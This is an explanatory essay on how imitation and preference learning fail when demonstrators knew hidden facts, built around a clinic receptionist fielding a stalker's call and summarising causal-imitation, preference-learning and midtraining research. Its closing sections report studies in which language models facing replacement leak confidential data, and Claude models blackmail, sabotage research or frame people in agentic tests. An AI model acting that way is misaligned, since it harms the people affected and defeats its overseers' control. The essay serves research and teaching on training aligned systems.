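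Wide ranges overlap by chance more often than narrow ones, and the disagreement score corrects for this. Each annotator marks a range on a scale from 0 to 1. An annotator's agreement with a colleague is the fraction of her range that his range covers, minus the width of his range, which is roughly the overlap expected if he had placed it at random. If she marks 0.2 to 0.4 and he marks 0.3 to 0.5, his range covers half of hers, and their agreement is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The disagreement score is the average of these agreements over the annotators, with the sign reversed. The formula ignores how far apart the ranges are, so two people who are certain of opposite ends of the scale get a lower disagreement score than two unsure people whose wide ranges just miss each other.

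Chen and Zhang tried the method by having crowdworkers rate the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and the similarity of 50 pairs of words. Some workers saw only the item. Others also saw the comment being answered or, for word pairs, a sentence using each word as context. Another group saw the item with extra guidelines, which other workers had written after discussing their disagreements in a chat room.

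On the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 25.7 per cent for comments and 21.4 per cent for word pairs. On the most disputed tenth, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2 per cent for comments and 22.2 per cent for word pairs. Each tenth was only five of 50 items, and extreme scores tend to fall when measured again. But that tendency should have appeared under either remedy, and only context significantly reduced ambiguity, while only the guidelines significantly reduced disagreement. When the researchers simulated giving each high-scoring item the remedy that matched its score, average ambiguity and average disagreement fell across the whole set, but neither drop was statistically significant.

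Nobody has shown that the method works on moral cases, and its ambiguity score detects only the missing facts that annotators notice. An annotator who pictures a daughter without realising it will feel sure of her verdict and mark a narrow range. If a colleague pictures a stranger just as confidently, the method classes the item as a disagreement, although naming the caller would settle it. In Chen and Zhang's study, the guidelines raised ambiguity on the most disputed word pairs, and the researchers suspect that workers who would otherwise have felt certain had begun to see other readings. Annotators at the clinic might similarly notice their own assumptions in a chat room once one of them mentioned the daughter.

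Disagreement between annotators can also fall without anyone changing their mind. One guideline told workers not to label a statement as toxic if it was about a policy rather than a person. Workers who follow it will give more uniform labels even if some of them still find such statements toxic.

A more direct test is to name the missing fact and ask again, as in the clinic's table, but this only works if somebody knows which fact to name. The annotators of *NoRA* (2026), a dataset of scenes filmed from a first-person view, listed missing facts that could change what the camera wearer should do.

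### Keeping every verdict

A dataset can also store all the verdicts and let its users decide how to combine them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) presents the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains 1,618 dilemmas posted in 2024 on the Reddit forum that also supplied Scruples. It has 51,776 verdicts, about 32 per dilemma, and each verdict comes with the commenter's reason in free text.

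The researchers put each dilemma to a model repeatedly and compared how often it called the behaviour acceptable with the share of commenters who did. The gap averaged 25 percentage points for the GPT models, which matched the commenters best, and about 34 points where commenters were almost evenly split. In those cases the models often settled on one verdict, much as a majority vote would.

Some of the difference may arise because the commenters read the original posts, while the models read retellings by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used retellings to keep the models from recognising the posts. When separate groups of readers answered questions about the main points of the two versions, such as who the narrator was and which action was in dispute, their answers matched on 86 to 92 per cent of the questions. But a retelling can keep the main points and still omit a detail that decided a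 close case.

Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the reasons into 60 types. The ten most common types made up 35.2 per cent of the values people mentioned and 81.6 per cent of those models mentioned. The researchers then prompted models with sets of values drawn from people's reasons on similar topics. The average difference fell from 22 points with the best earlier method, which pooled answers from several models, to 8. For the most evenly split dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5.

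This could suggest that commenters disagreed because they held different values. But if a model always gives the same answer, anything that makes its answers vary will bring it closer to an even split. The values do seem to have contributed something more specific, since prompts based on six broad moral categories brought no improvement. Even so, although the reasons show which values commenters appealed to, commenters may have reached their verdicts on other grounds first.

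Free-text reasons can also show that a verdict depends on a fact. In an example from the paper, a parent of two who could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school asks whether it is okay not to. One commenter finds the parent in the wrong "if you can afford it without putting your kids at risk", while another says that family comes first. The first verdict might change if the family's savings turned out to be small, but the second probably would not. The stored text preserves the first commenter's condition, but the program that sorted the reasons extracted only values, so the researchers' analysis treats both comments as expressions of what the commenters care about.

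The researchers kept only the two most common verdicts, which made up 98.6 per cent of the total. In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) list "not enough information" among the verdicts they dropped. Such comments were rare, but the commenters said outright that the description gave too little detail to judge.

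## When a hidden fact makes faithful imitation impossible

A Reddit commenter can reply that a story gives too little detail to judge, but an imitation learner has to produce an action for every input. That action won't be a request for more detail if nobody in the demonstrations made one. It then depends on how training treats hidden variables, meaning anything that influenced the recorded choice but that the learner cannot observe.

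Suppose the receptionist recognises every caller. On 30 per cent of calls, the caller is a man she knows is stalking the patient, and she declines to answer. On the other 70 per cent, the caller is a relative listed in the patient's file, and she says yes. The log stores only the question, which is always the same, and her reply.

### The average of her answers

Behaviour cloning finds the probability of answering, q, that makes the log most probable. The average loss per call, −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), is lowest where its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero, which is at q = 0.7. The trained system therefore answers 70 per cent of the time, which matches the log exactly, but the caller's identity has no effect on its answers. In 100 calls it refuses the relative 21 times (30 per cent of 70) and answers the stalker 21 times (70 per cent of 30), so it departs from what she did on 42 calls.

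Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result, which they call policy averaging. A teacher sees the whole situation S, and a student sees only part of it, f(S). When the student sees o, the policy that imitates best is E[π(S) | f(S) = o], where π is the teacher's policy. This is the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the situations that look like o to the student. The proof allows the student any policy that depends on what it sees, so a larger network would not change the result. Inverse reinforcement learning does not solve the problem either. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that its guarantees, like those of direct imitation, assume that the expert and the imitator observe the same things.

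A developer could instead make the system always take the more common action, or always decline. The table gives the results for 100 calls.

| Policy | Relative refused | Stalker answered | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 70% at random | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Always answer | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Always decline | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Always answering makes the fewest errors, but every error is an answer to the stalker. If answering him is c times as bad as refusing the relative, the total harm is 21 + 21c for copying the receptionist at random, 30c for always answering and 70 for always declining. Random copying is a 70:30 mixture of the other two policies, so its harm always falls between theirs. The system should always decline if c is above 7/3, as seems likely with a stalker. The log can't be used to estimate c, because the receptionist knew who was calling and never had to weigh the two harms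 against each other.

The best action for someone who doesn't know the hidden fact may be missing from the log. Weihs and colleagues describe a game with several doors. The first has a code lock and a reward of 1 behind it. One of the others has a reward of 2, and the rest have a penalty of 2. An expert who knows where the 2 is opens that door every time. With four doors, an imitator learns to pick at random among the three unlocked ones and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It would do better to work out the code and take the safe reward of 1, but the expert never demonstrates this. Similarly, the receptionist doesn't need to take a number and let the patient ring back, so the system never learns the one reply that suits a caller it can't identify.

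Weihs and colleagues propose imitating the teacher only where the student can reproduce the teacher's choice, and learning by trial and error from a reward elsewhere. Across 13 simulated tasks, this did better than imitation or reward alone. At the clinic, however, trial and error would mean telling strangers where the patient is. The clinic could more easily use another of their findings, that students learned better policies from teachers whose view of the situation was closest to their own. It could have the receptionist reply to typed questions without hearing the caller. She would presumably start taking messages, and the system could copy that.

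More calls of the original kind would not help, since they would only bring the estimate of q closer to 0.7, which is wrong for both callers. Nobody could tell from a longer log that anything was missing, either. A second clinic could have the same mix of callers but a receptionist who doesn't know who is calling and declines whenever another line is busy, which is 30 per cent of the time. Her log would look the same. A system that answers 70 per cent of calls at random would do as well there as she does, since both would answer the stalker on 21 calls in 100. At the first clinic, the same system would also answer him on 21 calls in 100, but the receptionist there never did.

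### When a hidden fact does no harm

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) give a test that separates the two clinics in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. The test starts from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect. X is the action and Y is the outcome that matters, which may be missing from the data. They call a case imitable if, in every world that fits the diagram, the learner can use the data to find a policy that gives Y the same distribution as the expert did. The learner's individual actions don't have to match the expert's.

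The test is to delete the arrows leading out of X, which removes the action's own effects, and check which paths still connect X to Y. Imitation is possible if some set Z of facts available to the learner blocks all of these paths, a condition Zhang and colleagues call the π-backdoor criterion. The learner's policy is then P(x | z), the expert's recorded behaviour given those facts. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no such set exists, no policy is guaranteed to work.

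The first clinic fails because the caller's identity affects both the receptionist's answer and the patient's safety, which creates a path between them that only the caller's identity could block. The second clinic passes because the busy line affects the answer but not the patient's safety, and the caller affects her safety but not the answer, so no path remains. The first clinic would also pass if it stored a number that identified the caller.

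Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dataset of motorway traffic filmed from drones. A driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see. In a simple version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while a system that has perfectly learned her recorded behaviour averages 0.5. If the tail light influenced her acceleration but didn't affect the outcome, imitating her could work.

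Recording more information can make imitation worse. In one experiment, the data also included whether a car on the left was braking, which depended on both the hidden tail light and the weather. The weather also affected the outcome. Once a learner uses the braking, the tail light and the weather become linked. If the car braked and the light was off, for example, bad weather is the likelier cause. This link opens a path between action and outcome that was closed before. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the distribution of outcomes for a clone given all the inputs differed from the expert's by 0.29, compared with 0.002 for a clone that ignored the braking.

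Hiding a cue also does no harm if the data contain what produced it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who responds to car horns and a learner with no microphone. With cameras on all sides, the learner can work out from the other cars when a horn would sound, and it matches the driver. Without the side camera, its reward falls from 1 to 0.5 whatever policy it adopts. Similarly, if the receptionist relied on a colleague's whispered warning that only repeated a note in the patient's file, a log that included the file but not the whisper would be enough for faithful imitation.

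Kumor and colleagues extend the test to a series of actions, where a later step can make up for an earlier one. Asking the stalker to wait on the phone does no harm if the next step is to check the file.

Sometimes the hidden fact matters only in certain circumstances. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, discuss a learner that doesn't know the speed limit and so drives at an average speed, too fast for winding roads and too slow for motorways. In heavy traffic, the limit doesn't affect how fast people drive, so the learner can copy them. The clinic could let a system handle calls about patients who have asked the desk to tell nobody anything, and pass the rest to a person. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding whether imitation is possible given such exceptions is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in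 all cases.

All these tests depend on the diagram, which can't be worked out from the log, since the two clinics have identical logs but different diagrams. In a moral case, whoever draws the diagram must also decide what belongs in Y and which facts bear on it. An engineer who thinks only about callers' satisfaction might leave out the arrow from the caller to the patient's safety, and the first clinic would then pass the tests.

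A system can also meet the definition without copying someone's moral conduct in the sense most people would mean. A system at the second clinic endangers the patient as often as the receptionist did, but on different calls, and if there were several patients, it might endanger different ones.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies these ideas to harder tasks, training simulated robots to get through mazes in a hidden wind. In one maze, an ant-like robot has a compass that the wind disturbs, and in the demonstrations the wind also affects how the expert turns. An ordinary imitator learns to turn when the compass points a certain way, then walks into walls when the wind changes. The new methods use the diagram to exclude the compass from the learner's inputs. They reached about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored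 causes almost always failed. The robot's orientation was also hidden from the learner, so the strict test failed, but the robot's position and joint angles gave the learner enough information to steer. A learner that sees only the receptionist's typed question has no comparable information to use.

### Separating what the expert knew from noise

Some influences on a choice are hidden from the person as well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline staff who set a profit margin for tickets using what they know about the season and coming events, which the dataset omits. The ticket price in the data also varies with operating costs that the staff didn't know about when they set the margin. A learner should copy how the staff respond to the season without copying the accidental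 effect of the costs.

Shao and colleagues write the recorded action as a = π(s, u) + n, where s is the recorded situation, u is what only the expert knew, and n is noise that averages zero. Ordinary cloning from the history of situations and actions fails because the noise has also affected the recent history, so the learned policy treats the effects of noise as reasons for the action. The method relies on older history instead, because if noise dies out after k steps, anything recorded more than k steps ago is unrelated to the present noise. Given only that older history, the recorded action should equal the right policy's action on average, and the algorithm searches for a policy that meets this condition.

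The method learns the policy E[π(s, u) | h], which is the expert's intended action given the history h, averaged over what she might have known. This is still policy averaging, but the method removes the noise and uses the history to narrow down the hidden fact. In the paper's simulations of ticket pricing and of three moving robots, it outperformed the alternatives, and plain cloning of the ticket prices did little better than acting at random. When the noise in the pricing task lasted 20 steps, the usable history was so old that the method did about as well as one that ignored the expert's knowledge.

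Their bound on how far the imitator can fall short of the expert has two parts. The first shrinks as the imitator fits the data better. The second measures how much of what the expert knew cannot be inferred from the history, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. If the clinic's log linked calls from the same number, the imitator might infer a good deal about a caller from five hang-ups in an hour, but it can infer nothing from a log of separate, identical questions.

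The assumptions are harder to defend for a receptionist than for an airline:

- *The noise adds to the action.* A cost can raise a price by ten pounds, but it is unclear what a crackling line would add to a "yes". The mathematics extends to separate options with an extra conversion step, though the idea fits judgements of amount better, such as how many days' leave to grant someone.
- *The noise fades.* A bad mood may last a shift. A misunderstanding of the confidentiality rule could last for years, and the method would then treat it as part of her policy.
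- *The noise has no direct effect on how good the outcome is.* If a faulty screen hides a warning from the receptionist, the fact it hides is one on which the patient's safety depends.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the noise generally can't be verified from data and that the method is unsuitable for some fields, particularly healthcare.

### When a learner takes its own answer as evidence

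Callers usually ask more than one question. Suppose that after "Is she there?" both callers ask when the patient will be finished. In the log, the receptionist answers the second question whenever she answered the first, and only then. Anyone reading the log can infer from her "yes" that the caller is the relative, because she says yes to nobody else.

A system trained to predict the log learns the same inference. When the stalker rings, it has a 70 per cent chance of answering "yes". That "yes" then becomes part of the conversation, and in the log a "yes" always came from someone who knew that the caller was safe. The system therefore predicts with certainty that the receptionist would answer the next question, and it gives the stalker the time when the patient will leave.

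Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. They illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who is told which is which. A system that imitates the expert without being told picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, although the correct probability is still 50 per cent.

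The remedy is to treat the system's own action as an intervention, written do(a), meaning that the action was set from outside and so gives no evidence about its usual causes. At the clinic, P(relative | the receptionist said yes) is 1, but P(relative | do(yes)) is still 0.7. The difference matters most when new information arrives. Suppose the system asks which doctor the patient is seeing, and the relative answers correctly on 80 per cent of calls and the stalker on 20 per cent. If the caller answers wrongly, the probability that he is the relative should fall from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.37. A deluded system keeps the probability at 1 because it has already ruled out the stalker.

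Ortega and colleagues simulated the problem with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often. They modelled an expert who knew the best machine and chose it 60 per cent of the time, then had the model play 20 rounds without that knowledge. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it mainly chose the best machine by the end of all three runs. These few runs only illustrate the mathematical argument, which doesn't depend on them.

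Language models face the same difficulty in principle, since they generate text one piece at a time and base each piece on what they have already written. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the conversation reveals the hidden fact, and more where it is ambiguous. A developer can prevent the delusion by letting the system act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact indicates what she would have done at each point. The receptionist could do this on practice calls. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem unsolved when the developer has only a stored log, and they stress that it would remain even if the log contained every possible conversation. Their argument concerns models trained purely to predict. Today's chatbots also go through reinforcement learning on their own outputs, which may make them less prone to the delusion.

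*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related failure. Suppose the clinic's staff rarely offered to check with the patient, and most of those who did were trainees who then blurted out the answer. A model asked to produce a call that ends well would avoid offering to check, because in the log the offer usually came before a bad ending. The prediction would be accurate, but the best policy might be to offer to check and then do it.

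### How preference learning combines what annotators imagined

In preference learning, the hidden variable can be whatever each annotator had in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the model. It may be a fact that an annotator assumed, her identity or values, a lapse of attention, or which of two sets of instructions she was following, and the mathematics is the same in each case.

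They prove that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives an option one point for every rival it ranks lower. If p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which a beats b, option a's Borda count is the average of p(a, b) over the options b. Under the theorem, a receives a higher learned score than b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from all the options, and a model that can give each option any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes the method under ideal conditions, and a particular chatbot may deviate from it.

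Suppose annotators compare three replies to the caller: confirming that the patient is there, declining to say, and denying that she is there. Ninety per cent imagine that the caller is a relative, and they rank confirming first, declining second and denying last. The other 10 per cent imagine a stalker, and they rank declining first, denying second and confirming last. The table shows how often annotators prefer each reply to each of the others.

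| Reply | Against confirm | Against decline | Against deny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Decline | 0.1 | – | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Deny | 0.1 | 0.0 | – | 0.1 |

"Confirm" wins however terrible the stalker's visit might be, because a comparison records which reply is better but not by how much. Suppose confirming to a relative is worth 1, confirming to a stalker is worth −100, and declining to either is worth 0. The average value of confirming is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so declining is clearly better.

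The Borda count can favour a reply that most annotators rank below another. If 40 per cent of annotators imagined a stalker, the other 60 per cent would prefer confirming to declining, but the totals would be 1.2 for "confirm" and 1.4 for "decline". "Decline" wins because it beats "deny" on every ballot. If "deny" had not been an option, "confirm" would have won. So the learned preference between two replies can depend on a third that the system may never use. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent falsely ranked "decline" last, its total would drop to 0.8 and "confirm" would win.

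The rule does no harm in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of average values if the hidden context shifts the value of every option independently, with variations of the same size and shape. The errors of slightly careless annotators might meet that condition, but the caller's identity doesn't, because it changes the value of "confirm" enormously and that of "decline" hardly at all.

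Numerical ratings would help in theory, since a model fitted to ratings by least squares learns the average value. But an annotator using a seven-point scale can't enter −100. They also prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the order of average values, even with unlimited data. Giving little weight to extreme values can be an advantage, they note, since a small group with violent preferences may not deserve to get its way. But the comparisons can't show whether the 10 per cent are such a group or the only annotators who thought of the stalker.

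### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a model should learn a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. In the simpler version of this "distributional preference learning", the model predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each output. The probability that people prefer output a to output b is then Φ((μₐ − μ_b)/√(σₐ² + σ_b²)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects how people judge that output.

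They tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between chatbot replies. For half the comparisons, annotators followed an instruction to choose the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half, the more harmless one. The researchers trained models on all the comparisons without indicating which instruction applied, so the instruction became hidden context. They measured its effect with r², the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for.

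| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the instructions lowered r² in both versions, as it should. But r² was 0.53 for the mixed data in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other, so a developer would need something to compare a single r² with to tell whether an important fact is missing.

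The researchers then looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of the jailbreak prompts. The two distributional models did worse when the researchers compared average scores, at 30.5 and 32.1 per cent. Comparing the low end of each range instead, the score that an output would exceed 99 per cent of the time, cut these rates to 20.3 and 13.4 per cent. With this method, both distributional models picked the more helpful reply to harmless prompts about 66 per cent of the time, against 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model. These figures describe only the scoring models, since the researchers did not train chatbots with them.

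At the clinic, the low end of the range for "confirm" would reflect the annotators who imagined a stalker, so the cautious rule would probably select "decline". The result would be the same if those 10 per cent had only found "Yes, she's here" too abrupt. The method can show that people judge "confirm" inconsistently, but not which fact divides them or how bad the worst case is. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people review the outputs with wide ranges, and they leave open the question of when the ranges are accurate.

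The method also works only if annotators imagined different people asking. If all of them had pictured a relative, "confirm" would have won every comparison. Without inconsistent choices, the method would not have produced a wide range, and the stalker would still get his answer.

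## When demonstrations are compatible with several rules

If the record showed who was calling, a learner could tell the stalker from the relative. But even a learner that sees everything the person saw and copies every example correctly can still learn a rule that fails on new cases.

One example was the log in which every caller was either a calm relative, whom the receptionist answered, or an agitated stranger, whom she refused. All her decisions fit the rules "tell relatives" and "tell calm callers", as well as two other rules based on relationship and tone.

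| Caller | Tell relatives | Tell calm callers | Tell only calm relatives | Tell anyone calm or related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm relative (in the log) | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Agitated stranger (in the log) | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Calm stranger (new) | Decline | Answer | Decline | Answer |
| Agitated relative (new) | Answer | Decline | Decline | Answer |

This is called underdetermination, where several rules fit the recorded examples equally well but differ on new cases. Unlike a missing input, it need not produce identical entries with different answers. Another thousand calls from calm relatives and agitated strangers would still fit all four rules, but a single call from a calm stranger would eliminate two of them.

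The number of rules that fit a log grows rapidly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of caller. If the log covers 100 of them, a rule can treat each of the other 924 either way, so 2⁹²⁴ rules fit the log, a number with 279 digits. No engineer would consider most of these rules, but the log doesn't exclude them. Which one a system learns depends on factors outside the log, including the design of the network, the training procedure and, for a language model, the text it was already trained on.

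Armstrong and Mindermann's problem was harder because their learner couldn't infer what the receptionist wants even with data on what she would do on every possible call. Here the learner lacks data on what she would do with a calm stranger, and somebody could collect it.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) named an earlier form of this problem. In its example, a system learns to drive from footage that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. "Brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" both fit the footage, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. The light is also much easier to detect than a pedestrian. But when the system drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a system that waits for the light never starts braking. Covering the dashboard makes the system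 worse at predicting the recorded actions but better at driving. If engineers don't know what to cover, they can ask an expert what to do in well-chosen situations, or let the system drive and see which rule works.

### Two values from the same cheeses

A developer could also try to determine which rule a language model learns from demonstrations by changing the text it trains on beforehand. Developers usually pretrain a model on a vast amount of text and then fine-tune it on demonstrations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage in between, training the model on synthetic documents that discuss its "model spec", a written description of how it should behave and why. Claude's constitution is an example of such a spec.

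In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the demonstrations were chats in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have that preference because cream cheese is cheap and easy to find, because it is American, or because they like it. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about one of the specs, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats. The copy with the affordability spec then preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

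The two models' training differed only in the documents, so the documents must have caused the difference in results. But training on many documents in favour of American values may make a model more pro-American even without the cheese chats, so the documents need not have changed what the model learned from the chats. Li and colleagues checked this with models that were trained on the documents and received general training but no cheese chats. These models showed the values less strongly than those that also received the chats.

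Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and calculated the combined effect separately. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the effect of having both documents and chats, beyond what each adds alone, is

T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model picks the affordable item 50 per cent of the time with neither the chats nor the documents, 52 per cent after the chats alone, 60 per cent after the documents alone and 62 per cent after both. The result is zero, because the chats added two points with or without the documents. If the last figure were 80 per cent, the result would be 18 points, and the documents would have changed what the model learned from the chats.

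Of the 12 results, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the combined effect was 0.16 for American values but slightly negative, and not significant, for affordability. In three models, the documents favouring American values had more effect without the cheese chats than with them. Baines and colleagues lacked some of the original data and scoring code and trained each model only once, so they may have missed small effects. Still, an explanation doesn't reliably determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, at least in models of this size.

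### When a few examples point the other way

Baines and colleagues found a much stronger effect in a setting they designed. The model works as a dispatcher in an invented world and assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents describes dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Another describes dispatchers who follow a charter that never mentions price. Under the charter, a crew must have enough skill for the run, fewer than three runs that week and any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties.

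After one of these sets of documents, each model received 8,192 demonstrations in which the cheapest crew was also the right one under the charter. In later cases where the two motives led to different crews, the model that had read about the charter chose the charter's crew 90 per cent of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

Then the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining is not robust to small amounts of conflicting data.

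A kinder reading is that a system that fits its data should change its answer once 164 demonstrations favour the cheapest crew over the charter's. "Choose the cheapest" then fits every example, while "follow the charter" fits 98 per cent of them, so the examples no longer leave the question open. Whether the change is a fault depends on where the other 2 per cent came from. If the receptionist deliberately refused a few calm strangers, those calls are the most informative in the log. But if she refused them because she was distracted, a learner that treats those calls as decisive will learn her mistakes as policy.

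Talking to the models would not have revealed the change, because the charter models trained with and without the contrary examples knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to claim that they preferred following rules to making a profit. The charter documents made much less difference when the researchers trained a different model by rewarding it for correct choices on the same ambiguous tasks, instead of showing it the choices. Without written reasoning, the models came to favour the cheapest crew regardless of which documents they had read.

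Baines and colleagues also tested whether models can learn a rule from documents when no demonstration shows it. Seven clauses of the charter can decide a case. The researchers fine-tuned models on cases that involved only five of them, this time with demonstrations that clearly favoured the charter. The models learned those five clauses fully, even without reading any documents about the charter. On the other two, reading the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, and from 26 to 37 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The gain shrank when the researchers removed the worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

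So a demonstration that separates two rules teaches as much as a great deal of explanation. Explanation matters most for cases that nobody can demonstrate, but it only partly worked in those cases. These results come mainly from one artificial task, with a single training run for most conditions. Baines and colleagues used public methods and expect that AI companies have better ones.

### An assistant about to lose its job

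Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem, in which a language model handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The demonstrations were ordinary single-exchange conversations with no tools and no threat of replacement. Good behavior in such conversations is compatible with many rules about what an assistant should do when its own position is threatened.

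The researchers compared models trained on demonstrations that included written reasoning with models that first read documents about the spec. Baines and colleagues later remeasured the released models. The table shows the share of runs in which each model did something harmful.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines | Qwen3-32B, Li | Qwen3-32B, Baines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
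| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents helped Qwen2.5 greatly. For Qwen3, their advantage over demonstrations with reasoning was seven points in the original measurements and only three in the repeat. That advantage also disappeared with enough demonstrations. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000, and at the upper end Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. It committed almost no harmful acts either way, so the test can't separate the methods at that point. With fewer demonstrations, the documents reduced the number needed. Reaching a similar result using demonstrations with reasoning alone took about ten times as many for Qwen3 and 40 times as many for Qwen2.5.

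The spec's content makes these results less surprising. The spec discusses how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, why a good end may not justify harmful means, and how a model might draw on Buddhist philosophy to accept its own impermanence. The documents did not include the email scenario, but they directly addressed the temptation in it. A spec about honesty or kindness might have helped less.

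Contrary examples weakened this effect too. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2 per cent of the demonstrations with ones that violated the spec, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful acts rose from 6 to 31 per cent. Without the documents it was 65 per cent, so they still gave considerable protection. When 20 per cent of the demonstrations were contrary, the model given the documents returned to its original rate. Qwen3 changed more gradually.

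To test whether the documents helped because they gave reasons or only because they gave more detail, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, split them into many smaller rules. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the smaller rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

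In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found little difference between giving no reason for a set of rules, saying that the model's constitution assigned them, and deriving them from American interests. However, they used one small model and trained it only once on each version. Protecting America's lead in AI is also an odd reason to avoid harming people, and a better reason might have had more effect.

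Training on documents that don't explain a spec may have less effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behave well, and another on a similar number about systems that behave badly. The copies differed on questions closely related to the documents. After further training in reasoning, they showed no consistent difference in realistic chats or agentic tasks, and on some tests the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. The documents explained why each fictional system acted as it did, but they didn't explain the rules that OpenAI wanted its own model to follow.

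### Good conduct with and without reasons

The demonstrations themselves can also include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues tried this after finding that Claude models sometimes misbehaved as agents. In their tests, a model pursuing a goal comes across a chance to advance it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, did such things in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over the three kinds of test.

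The researchers had Claude generate about 10,000 transcripts of similar temptations and kept only those in which it behaved well. These transcripts showed almost exactly the behaviour they wanted in the situations they would test, but training on them reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent.

Part of the reason may be that the demonstrations fit more than one rule. In one of these transcripts, the assistant has to assess a fishing boat's damaged propeller while staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival AI system. It doesn't sabotage anything, but its answer is mostly about the urgency of the repair and what the situation means for its goals. A learner could take from this that sabotage is wrong, or that urgent repairs come first. Those rules might lead to different behaviour the next time it is asked for help and no boat is waiting.

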